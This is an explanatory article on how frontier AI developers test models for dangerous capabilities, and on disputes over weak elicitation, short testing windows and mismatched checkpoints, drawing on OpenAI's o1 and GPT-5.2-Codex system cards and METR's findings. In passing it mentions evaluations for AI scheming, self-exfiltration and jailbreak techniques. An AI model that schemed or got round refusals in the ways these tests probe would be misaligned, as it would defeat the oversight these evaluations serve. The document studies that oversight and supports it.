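# Disputes over elicitation, testing time and tested checkpoints in frontier AI risk assessments

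## What a below-threshold conclusion claims, and three ways testing can undermine it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human help. Starting in 2023, the leading developers published safety frameworks, which are policies that define levels of dangerous ability and set out what the company will do if a model reaches one. A level that triggers stronger safeguards is called a threshold. With a new model, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests and the risk ratings, and usually concludes that the model has not reached the threshold in question. Outsiders have disputed several of these below-threshold conclusions, arguing that testers made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities, had too little time,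 or tested a different version from the one users received.

### A model that was not "High"

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for long programming jobs. OpenAI judged it very capable in cybersecurity, more so than any model it had deployed before, but short of "High". Under the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High more concretely as the ability to write working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial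 sites.

A High rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to meet a stricter standard of security controls, to have strong safeguards against cyber misuse before external release, and to guard against the model itself misbehaving in large-scale internal use. The security controls applied to GPT-5.2-Codex anyway, because OpenAI was treating the model as High in biology, which requires the same standard. The below-threshold conclusion in cybersecurity meant that the other two cyber requirements did not apply. OpenAI still kept the cyber safety training and monitoring it had introduced with an earlier Codex model, which gave some protection against cyber misuse.

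The rating rested mainly on three sets of tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI gave it a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a scaffold, software that lets a model call tools and act in steps. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in web applications, measured whether the model succeeds consistently, with three runs per challenge. OpenAI ran only 34 of its 40 challenges because it had trouble porting the rest. The Cyber Range tested complete operations on an emulated network, and GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded at least once in 16 attempts in eight of the 11 scenarios. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran its own challenges and found success rates of 79% on simulated network attacks, 80% on finding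 and exploiting vulnerabilities and 49% on evading detection. The model solved none of Irregular's longer, multi-stage scenarios.

OpenAI treats excellent performance on all three sets as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the exercises lack active defenders and the clutter of a real network. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, reviewed the results with senior management and decided that the model was not consistent enough for a High rating.

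### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Such a rating rests on an inability argument, which is that the system is safe in this respect because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the steps for cyber risk. The developer begins with a specific danger, for example that the model lets a technically minded non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. It then picks proxy tasks, which are safe and gradable stand-ins for the real attack, and sets a score that corresponds to an apprentice's skill. Finally, it runs the model on the tasks and shows that the model scores below that level. These steps assume that the tasks predict real-world performance, that the score is set at the right level, and that the test brought out what the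 model can do.

Most of the later disputes concern the last of these assumptions. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A test with too little elicitation gives a score below the model's real level. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) described an asymmetry between success and failure. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, and no later finding will change this, but a failure may be due to either a lack of ability or the test itself. Tests therefore establish a lower bound on ability, while a below-threshold conclusion claims an upper bound.

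The gap between a model's first test result and what it can do with a better scaffold can be wide. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

Some failures of this sort are easy to recognise afterwards. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, advises evaluators to read failed attempts and separate "spurious" failures, which an easy fix to the set-up would remove, from real limits of the model. Goemans and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule, under which evaluators keep improving the prompts, the scaffold and the training until no spurious failures remain and further effort brings little improvement. The rule is sensible, but a technique that nobody has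 thought of yet could still improve the model's performance.

Barnett and Thiergart come close to saying that tests show nothing about upper bounds on a model's capabilities, and they hold that even very thorough testing cannot fix this under current methods. This seems right as a claim about proof, but it is too strong as a guide to practice, for two reasons. First, as they grant, the relevant limit for misuse is what human attackers could get out of the model, and evaluators can hope to outdo at least the less skilled ones. Second, the model's distance from the threshold matters. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, gives GPT-2, a weak early language model, as an example where catastrophe is unlikely even though nobody can rule out every future scaffold. It recommends a margin of safety, which developers can measure by testing the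 model on easier versions of the dangerous task and seeing how difficult a version it can complete. That margin is thin for models near a threshold, which are the ones people argue about.

### The decision rule

OpenAI's framework describes any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability. The company commits to taking this uncertainty into account but does not say how much allowance it will make. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, objects to this omission. It argues that the purpose of the tests is to set an upper bound on ability, and that a developer can only do so by adding a safety buffer to the results, which is a conservative estimate of what better elicitation or better tests would add.

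The three charges that critics bring correspond to three parts of such a buffer. A below-threshold conclusion holds only if

*measured result + allowance for further elicitation + allowance for longer testing + allowance for changes between the tested and the shipped version < threshold.*

The elicitation allowance covers better scaffolds, prompts and training, including whatever outsiders will invent after release. Longer testing adds further attempts at the same tasks, so that rare successes have a chance to appear. (It also gives testers time to repair a faulty set-up, but that gain belongs under elicitation, and nobody should count it twice.)

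The version allowance exists because testers often work on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights from one point in training, while the developer continues training. Test results also depend on how the model is configured. OpenAI attributed part of GPT-5.2-Codex's gain on capture-the-flag challenges to "compaction", a feature that lets the model keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. A tester without that feature would have measured a weaker system than the one OpenAI released. Sometimes a difference between versions is deliberate and useful. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a variant that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

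To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a developer has a suite of 100 hacking tasks and sets its threshold at 60 solved. The tested checkpoint solves 38. Experience with earlier models suggests that another month of work on the scaffold could add 12, more attempts could add 4, and the remaining training could add 3. The total is 57, three below the threshold, so the conclusion holds. But if an earlier model gained 18 from a month of scaffold work, the total becomes 63 and the conclusion no longer follows, even though the measured score is still 38 and the model may be well below the threshold.

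The developer could spend the month instead of guessing. If the score rises to 49 and the testers then expect no more than 2 further points from elicitation, the total is 58, and more of it is measured. Testing the shipped version would bring the version allowance to zero. Adding the allowances to the score is only an approximation, since a better scaffold may help a better checkpoint more, but it is much more accurate than comparing 38 with 60 directly, which treats all three allowances as zero.

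The right size for these margins is partly an empirical matter, and METR has published research meant to inform the margin for later improvements to AI agents. Goemans and colleagues would set the threshold itself low, which is arithmetically equivalent to adding a margin. According to the LessWrong critique, developers who are unwilling to delay a release would do better to test earlier and include a buffer than to fit every test into the last days before launch.

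### What a run of failures can rule out

Part of the allowance for longer testing follows from elementary statistics. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 0.05. At any higher rate, *n* failures in a row would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

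| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate (3/*n*) | Chance that a model with a 2% success rate fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% (exactly: 22%) | 0.78 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.13 |

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, a tester who makes 12 attempts will usually see no successes. The tester would need about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A 2% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

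A "fail" in the Cyber Range results means 16 attempts without a success, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios, Financial Capital and HTTPS Oracle, that an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had passed. The newer model may be worse at them, but chance could also explain the result, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 44% of cases. With only 11 scenarios, one lucky success in a scenario the model would otherwise fail raises the combined score by nine points.

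The formula assumes independent attempts, but attempts that share a broken scaffold are not independent. If the model cannot call its tools properly, a thousand runs will fail just as ten would, and 3/*n* will give a small bound on the success rate with the broken scaffold, not with a working one. More attempts cannot make up for poor elicitation. Rare successes also don't matter for every threshold. OpenAI reads High as requiring consistency, because even occasional mistakes would expose a large-scale operation, and on that reading a 2% success rate that testers missed would not change the rating. The same miss could change the conclusion for a threshold where one success would be a catastrophe.

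### Weak test, poor disclosure, wrong rating

Critics often fail to separate three complaints that need different evidence. A test is weak if its set-up, its length or the model version tested could easily have caused it to miss the ability in question. Disclosure is poor if readers cannot tell whether the test was weak. A below-threshold rating is wrong if the shipped model had reached the threshold.

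How thorough a test was, how well it was disclosed and what the model can do are separate questions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with a model called Astra before public release, but SecureBio received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and published all of this. Its good disclosure doesn't settle what Astra could do, and neither does the shortness of its test.

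The Cyber Range table has the opposite fault, because it gives only passes and fails. Sixteen attempts per scenario is a moderate effort, but a reader cannot tell whether a pass means one success or sixteen. The card's text also does not give the CVE-Bench score that would have counted towards High. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation or the judgment, though the judgment may have been sound.

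A higher score on a second test does not by itself show that a rating was wrong. Project Naptime showed that the earlier test of GPT-4 Turbo was very weak, but not that the model could carry out a whole cyber operation, which is the sort of capability a threshold like High describes. A better result undermines the rating only if it reaches the threshold, or comes so close that it would do so with reasonable allowances.

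Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends on the complaint. The developer asserts the upper bound, so it has to justify the allowances, and a critic can fairly object that one is missing without showing that the model is dangerous. A critic who says that the rating was false has to prove it. The developer can also decline to assert the bound, as OpenAI did seven weeks later for its next Codex model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card treated the model as High in cybersecurity but stated that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

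## Promises to test the worst case, and early shortfalls (2023 to autumn 2024)

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks within three months of each other in 2023. Both recognised that a plain test of the finished product could miss dangerous abilities, and promised more thorough testing. By autumn 2024, Anthropic had admitted to leaving standard elicitation techniques out of some of its tests, and METR had finished testing a new OpenAI model without finding the limits of its abilities.

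### What the companies promised

Anthropic (2023) wrote elicitation into the definition of its threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model would count as ASL-3, the first level with strict safeguards, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. It would also count if it did so only after further work costing less than 1% of its original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, Anthropic would have to ask what the model could do after nearly $1 million of scaffolding, tools, prompting and fine-tuning (extra training for a narrower purpose), using the best techniques it knew. Anthropic also committed to pausing training or delaying releases if its safeguards fell behind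 its models' capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out risk ratings from Low to Critical for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI promised to rate each model with and without its safeguards, and to test for the "worst known case". For the ratings without safeguards, it would test the base model with tailored prompts, as well as versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. It would repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms.

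In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, its testers discover a much better prompting technique. Using it, they estimate that a model still in training will reach Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are in place. The forecast changes although nobody has changed the model, so OpenAI understood in 2023 that a risk rating depends on the tester's skill.

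But the "worst known case" depends on how hard the testers look, and OpenAI set no minimum effort or testing time and no buffer below the threshold. OpenAI promised independent audits of its tests, but its own Safety Advisory Group, executives or board would decide when they took place. OpenAI could therefore launch a model without an audit and still comply.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed numbers in its policy with broader requirements. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required testers to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. Testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights or get round the model's refusals, so they would test versions without safety training. If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

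| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Best known techniques, up to 1% of training cost | "Worst known case", including versions fine-tuned for misuse | What a realistic attacker could do, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum |
| Full re-test | Every three months | When effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | At 4 times the effective compute, or after six months of better elicitation |
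| Margin below the threshold | Sixfold buffer | None stated | Informal forecasts of further gains |

Anthropic said it made these changes because the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and because the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It now aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming due for assessment. Anthropic's arguments are reasonable, and a realistic attacker is a better standard than a share of training cost, which measures spending rather than skill. But the old numbers had the advantage that a reviewer could check whether Anthropic had met them.

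The new intervals also let models advance considerably between full tests. In a footnote, Anthropic informally estimated that techniques applied after training improve models each year by as much as tripling their compute would. Six months of such improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by √3, or about 1.7. A new model with just under four times the effective compute could therefore be almost 4 × 1.7, or about 7 times, ahead of the last fully tested model before the policy required another round. That exceeds the old sixfold buffer, if the buffer is read in the same units. Anthropic's informal forecasts were supposed to cover the difference, but the policy set no size for them.

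Both companies have since rewritten these documents. OpenAI replaced the beta right before it released its o3 model in 2025, according to the LessWrong commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, centers on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and includes provisions on the timing and access of external reviewers.

### An early estimate of what elicitation adds

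Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to quantify the elicitation allowance in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which Anthropic's revised policy links to. They surveyed published techniques rather than running new experiments, and covered five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and generating better training data. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on the same benchmark.

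Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. By these figures, one ordinary technique would use up most of a sixfold buffer, and two that worked independently would exceed it several times over.

These figures may overstate the gain a tester should expect. People publish techniques that work, so a survey of published techniques leaves out the failures, and two techniques may fix the same weakness. Anthropic's estimate of threefold a year is much lower, but it describes the average trend. A safety margin has to cover the dangerous task that a new technique helps most, where the gain could be far above average.

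The figures are also specific to 2023 models. Testers then had to add chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in words before answering. A year later OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason this way by default, so the technique no longer counts as an extra. Other gains took its place, because the o1 models worked badly with scaffolds that suited earlier models.

### Anthropic's account of its own lapses

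In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic reported its first review of how well it had followed the original policy. The company admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its "placeholder" evaluations, the provisional tests in that policy. It had also identified some evaluations where standard techniques, such as chain-of-thought or best-of-N (having the model produce several answers and keeping the best), might have produced "slightly better" performance.

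Anthropic concluded that these shortfalls posed minimal risk because it had used the three extra days to improve the tests, the replacement evaluations were more accurate than the placeholders, and the results still put its models sufficiently far from the thresholds.

The late finish hardly matters, and a rule that discouraged the extra work would be a bad one. The missing elicitation is more serious, because the 2023 policy counted whatever the best known techniques could bring out of a model at modest cost. A test without chain-of-thought or best-of-N therefore did not measure what the threshold referred to. Such techniques can make a large difference. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts and the tester can recognise a correct solution, ten attempts raise the chance of getting one to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, though they add nothing if the model never solves the task.

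Anthropic's announcement did not include scores with and without the techniques, so readers cannot tell whether omitting them affected the results. Its models may well have been far enough from the thresholds for the omission to make no difference. The company deserves credit for reporting a fault that no outsider had found. It concluded that it should track compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility, though flexibility would help with a missed deadline but not with a missing technique. The revised policy also provided for a third party to review about once a year whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

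### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Employees told the newspaper that leaders had pressed them to meet the launch date, and one complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

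These positions are closer than they look. A team can run every planned test in a week if the set-up works, so OpenAI could truthfully say that it had skipped nothing. But a week makes it difficult to do the other work the beta called for, such as fine-tuning versions for particular kinds of misuse and trying again when a scaffold fails. OpenAI had never set a time limit for testing, so it did not break one.

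Red-teaming of GPT-4o, in which outside experts looked for harmful behaviour without a fixed set of tests, went on for longer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, quotes OpenAI's system card as dating the experts' access from early March to late June. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch and six more after users already had the model, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the framework's own tests.

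### METR's six days with o1-preview

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models in a series that reasons at length before answering. According to OpenAI's system card (2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR ended its work on 9 September, so it had twelve days with o1-mini and six with o1-preview itself.

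METR tested the models as agents, giving them tools and multi-step tasks in a virtual environment. In a simple scaffold, the models did worse than public models. They struggled to use the tools and to react when something went wrong, although they seemed better than public models at writing code in a single step, making plans and correcting others' mistakes.

METR then adapted the scaffold to these strengths. For example, it had the agent generate several options at each step and choose among them. It also had the o1 models advise other models. With the adapted scaffolds, the agents performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. The changes for o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models. A generally better scaffold should have helped those models too, so the first low score seems to have come mostly from a poor fit between o1-preview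 and the original scaffold.

The comparison with Claude is slightly uneven because Claude's score came from the simple scaffold. This probably matters less than METR having only a few days to develop the adaptations, since they did little for other models. That small amount of work had raised o1-preview from below the public models to level with the best of them, and METR could not know how much more another month of work would add.

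METR wrote that the models did not exceed the best public model, "though we could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". OpenAI gave METR's reasons in the system card: the models reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR believed that only a small share of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits, and that more computing time per task or a little fine-tuning would improve the results.

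METR also warns, in its guide to testing autonomous abilities, that evaluators will overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious. For GPT-4o, METR reviewed 152 failed runs and sorted the mistakes into real, spurious and "tradeoff" ones. Calling a failure fixable is a prediction, and the only sure way to test it is to fix the problem and run the task again, which METR had little time to do in six days.

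In METR's tests of AI research skills, the adapted agent made real progress on two of seven difficult tasks, somewhat less than the best public model, but a slow connection to OpenAI's models made the comparison imprecise. Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour, judged that o1-preview could not scheme in ways that would lead to catastrophe. However, it had put only modest effort into elicitation and cautioned that current tests could not definitively rule out such scheming.

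None of this shows that OpenAI should have withheld the model. The beta allowed release at Medium or below, and OpenAI rated o1-preview Low for autonomy. To reach High, a model would have to do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a real production codebase, and that work would have to bring self-improvement significantly closer. Partial progress on two of seven tasks falls far short of that, although METR did not claim to have ruled out that level of capability.

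The Low rating itself is easier to dispute. Under the beta's wording, a model with basic scaffolding could reach Medium by completing well-specified coding tasks on even a toy repository. The final o1-preview fixed 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and OpenAI expected better prompting, more computing time or fine-tuning to raise the score. OpenAI nevertheless judged that the model had not advanced far enough in self-improvement, acquiring resources or copying itself out of the company's control to receive a Medium rating, which would not have stopped the release.

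### When the unsafeguarded version is not the worst case

OpenAI kept part of its 2023 promise when it tested o1-preview. It tested a research version without the final safety training and a "near-final" version with it. OpenAI reported that the released model did better than the near-final one on several tests.

| Test | Without safety training | Near-final, with safety training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
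| Professional hacking challenges | About the same as final | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| ProtocolQA (troubleshooting biology experiments) | 74.5% | 73.1% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

OpenAI called the improvements slight in its introduction to the risk tests but "nontrivial" next to the individual results. It said the higher SWE-bench score did not change the rating, which is plausible for a model so far below High. But the final model also outscored the version without safety training on two of the three tests. Testing that version removes the effect of refusals, but it does not guarantee a measurement of the worst case, because developers can keep improving the released model in other ways.

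The scaffold could matter more than the version. OpenAI gave its models simple computer tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, with ten attempts at each, using both its own scaffolds and a web-browsing scaffold from the company Ranger. On ordering DNA, o1-mini scored 0% with OpenAI's scaffold and 100% with Ranger's. On finding a published virus sequence in a public database, o1-preview scored 100% with OpenAI's scaffold and 0% with Ranger's, while the version without safety training scored 0% with OpenAI's. Testers who each tried only one of these combinations could have reached opposite conclusions about the same task.

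OpenAI had also promised to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. The system card lists custom training among its elicitation methods but contains no result for an o1-preview trained for a specific misuse. The only model that OpenAI labels as fine-tuned in the results is the older GPT-4o, in the test of laboratory jobs. OpenAI may have run such tests on o1-preview without reporting them, which would be a failure of disclosure rather than of testing.

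## The o1 system card and the checkpoint behind it (December 2024 to January 2025)

On 5 December 2024 OpenAI released o1, the full version of the model it had previewed in September. On several tests in its system card, o1 did worse than o1-preview. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had run some of those tests on an earlier checkpoint than the one users received. Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI added an account of the checkpoints to the card. By then it had launched an improved o1, which the card did not cover.

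### One sentence on page 15

OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, as it had rated o1-preview. As a precaution, it gave the same ratings to the versions with and without safety training.

OpenAI wrote that the version of o1 used in its risk tests was "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that had already gone through safety training. It warned that results for the deployed model might differ because of final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. It did not say what had changed since the near-final version, how much the changes might raise the scores, or whether the card's refusal tests used the same version.

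A note thirteen pages later, in the persuasion section, states that the o1-preview figures in the card came from the final version of that model. OpenAI was therefore comparing an unfinished o1 with a finished o1-preview.

### Lower scores than the preview

| Test | o1-preview (final) | o1 (near-final) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, collegiate level | 25% | 13% |
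| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests), ten attempts | 37% | about 24% |

In the hacking figures, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, with up to 60 rounds of tool use in each. The MLE-bench figures are the share of past contests in which the model would have won at least a bronze medal.

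Some of these gaps mean little. OpenAI does not use the high-school challenges to set its ratings. It had just over a hundred challenges in total. If each level had about 35, the professional gap is a single challenge and the collegiate gap is about four. At the professional level, the change in testing method also moved the scores more than the change of model did. OpenAI reported a score of 7.3% for o1-preview on professional challenges in September and 16% in December, after updating its methodology.

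Still, o1 was OpenAI's new flagship, so its lower scores than o1-preview's in hacking, programming and machine learning need an explanation. OpenAI attributed the gap on the hacking challenges largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. It judged that o1, like o1-preview, did not advance real-world hacking enough for a Medium rating.

That explanation weakens the conclusion it accompanies. If o1 lost points because it misunderstood the task, the score reflects how well it follows instructions as well as its hacking skill, and a patient attacker could supply better instructions. OpenAI found that o1 often began with a reasonable strategy and good insights but sometimes executed them poorly, failed to change course or missed a key step. Some of those failures reflect real limits in ability, but OpenAI did not estimate how many were of each type.

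### A critic and an employee

The analyst Dylan Patel asked publicly what OpenAI had done to make o1 worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and that this version should be better than the checkpoint behind the MLE-bench scores. In another thread, roon said that the earlier checkpoint did not follow instructions as well and that the actual o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

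Zvi Mowshowitz brought these replies to a wider audience in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a long review of the card. He had already drafted the review when he learned that the risk tests did not reflect the released model, and he had to rewrite it. On 11 December he sent OpenAI the draft and asked which parts of the card applied to the released o1. Two days later he had received no substantive answer.

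Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of communicating badly and publishing results for the wrong model, and said it might never have run the risk tests on the right one. He also argued that OpenAI had done too little to elicit the model's abilities, so that many scores were implausibly low even for a weaker checkpoint. He objected that the card did not cover o1 pro, a complaint critics repeated about later Pro versions.

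He did not claim that o1 was dangerous. He would not have been surprised if o1 deserved a Medium rating in more categories, but a High rating would have surprised him. He worried more about the precedent, because the same mistakes could one day lead to a model with High abilities being rated Medium and released.

When asked why OpenAI did not rerun the tests and revise the document, roon answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more system cards. roon added that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off what they could do.

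This reasoning is backwards. When the released model is more capable than the tested checkpoint, using the old scores in an advertisement only undersells the product, but using them to certify safety understates the risk, because the certificate asserts an upper limit on the model's ability. By insisting that the real o1 was better, roon weakened the case for relying on the published scores to certify its safety. A sound argument for not repeating every test is that the scores were so far below the threshold that no plausible improvement would reach it, but roon did not make that argument in the exchanges that Mowshowitz quotes.

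### What OpenAI added on 19 December

OpenAI's revised card names two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". OpenAI ran the preparedness tests, which determine the risk ratings, on the near-final checkpoint. External red-teamers also used that checkpoint. OpenAI ran the ordinary safety tests, such as those for refusals, jailbreaks and hallucinations, on the December release, along with the chain-of-thought safety and multilingual tests.

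The company argued that the earlier risk results still applied because both checkpoints shared the same base model and the later training had brought only incremental improvements in following instructions and formats. A footnote dates this passage to 19 December, although the page still lists its last update as 5 December. Another footnote excludes the improved o1 of 17 December from the card.

The argument about the shared base model has some force, since about two weeks of extra post-training does not usually give a model new knowledge of virology. But OpenAI had said that weak instruction-following was the main cause of the low hacking scores, and it now said it had improved instruction-following. The scores therefore could not be expected to carry over. At most the ratings could, if the improvement was too small to reach the next threshold.

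OpenAI had some evidence about the size of such improvements, because o1-preview's SWE-bench score had risen by 13 points between the near-final and final versions. For o1, OpenAI published neither a comparable pair of scores nor an allowance for the difference. It published only its determination that the results were "applicable".

For cybersecurity, the determination was probably right. If the released o1 had only caught up with o1-preview, it would have matched a model that OpenAI had already rated Low. In January OpenAI rated o3-mini Low too, although it solved 21% of both the collegiate and the professional challenges in a slightly updated set. By the standard OpenAI was applying, o1 would have needed a large jump to reach Medium. OpenAI could have made the o1-preview part of this argument in a few lines in December.

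Even with the revised account, readers cannot match every result to a version. OpenAI lists the chain-of-thought tests under the December release, but its description of the main one, a search for deceptive reasoning, still refers to 100,000 answers from o1-preview. In the new passage, OpenAI also says that external red teaming was done on the near-final checkpoint, while a later section describes red-teamers working with various snapshots between October and early December.

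### Where the charges were wrong, and where they hold

The card did disclose that it was out of date, in the sentence about the near-final model, but Mowshowitz overlooked this and asked, with some exasperation, why OpenAI hadn't found the time to mention it. He had read the card section by section and written a complete draft before he understood that the tested o1 was not the released one. A disclosure that such a reader overlooks is inadequate, and even a reader who noticed it could not have worked out which tests it covered or how much it mattered.

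Mowshowitz also overstated how much of the card concerned another model. He noted that o1 scored lower than o1-preview (0.72 against 0.84) on StrongReject, a benchmark of published techniques for getting round a model's refusals, and hoped that the released version had reversed the drop. By OpenAI's later account, 0.72 was the released version's score, though Mowshowitz could hardly have known this before 19 December.

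OpenAI's original card says that METR tested "an earlier checkpoint of o1". Mowshowitz had assumed that METR had the final model, because its results were better than OpenAI's own. The correction strengthens the case against the card. If METR had used the final model, a better checkpoint could have explained its better results. Since it used an earlier one, differences in tasks and elicitation become more important as explanations. The American and British AI safety institutes also tested o1 before release, but the card says only that they had "a version" of it and omits their findings.

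The central charge is correct, because OpenAI published no preparedness result for the model it released on 5 December. The company described a "final sweep" of tests before launch, but later said that the reported sweep used the near-final checkpoint. If it had run the same tests on the released model, it could have published those scores instead of arguing that the older ones applied. It may have run some checks privately, which would reduce the risk but give readers no results to examine.

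Mowshowitz went too far in calling the hacking results obsolete and uninformative. If training after the near-final checkpoint only improved the model, that checkpoint's score is still a lower bound on the final model's. The problem also doesn't affect every category equally. For biology, experts from the company Signature Science worked through 34 scenarios with a version of o1 that lacked safety training. They rated 22 Medium, 12 Low and none High. Poor instruction-following probably mattered less there than in automated tests, because an expert can rephrase a request that the model has misread, while a misplaced command can end an automated attempt.

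### What METR found

As with o1-preview, METR tested o1 as an agent on multi-step tasks. With a simple scaffold, o1 again seemed to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, most notably by having the agent choose among six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 performed about as well as humans who had two hours for each task. It also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Claude's score again came from the simple scaffold.

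Letting an agent choose among several options at each step can have a large effect because errors accumulate. An agent that must get ten steps in a row right, and gets each one right 90% of the time, finishes the task in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). If choosing among options raises that to 97% per step, it finishes in about 74% (0.97¹⁰). These figures are invented, and real agents can often recover from a mistake, but they show how a modest change to the scaffold can make a model that looked poor look strong.

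METR did not regard its result as a good upper bound on what o1 could do. This echoed its experience with o1-preview, whose abilities METR had also been unable to bound. For o1, it gave these reasons:

- The first efforts to adapt the scaffold had produced a significant improvement.
- Even after that, METR judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be likely spurious. In some, the agent failed to use its tools correctly.
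- METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.
- The model reasoned impressively and solved a task that METR had never seen a public model solve, in which the agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experiment.

METR lacked information about tool formats that OpenAI could easily have provided. A model trained to call its tools in one format may perform worse with another, and outside testers then have to guess which works. OpenAI knew the format, and telling METR would have required neither extra days of testing nor access to the model's weights.

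The same weakness shows up in OpenAI's own autonomy tests. For its agentic tasks, such as setting up a server that runs a language model, OpenAI used a simple harness written for o1-preview and o1-mini. The harness picked out tool calls from the text of the model's answers, so a checkpoint that followed formats poorly was likely to lose points for reasons unrelated to its ability.

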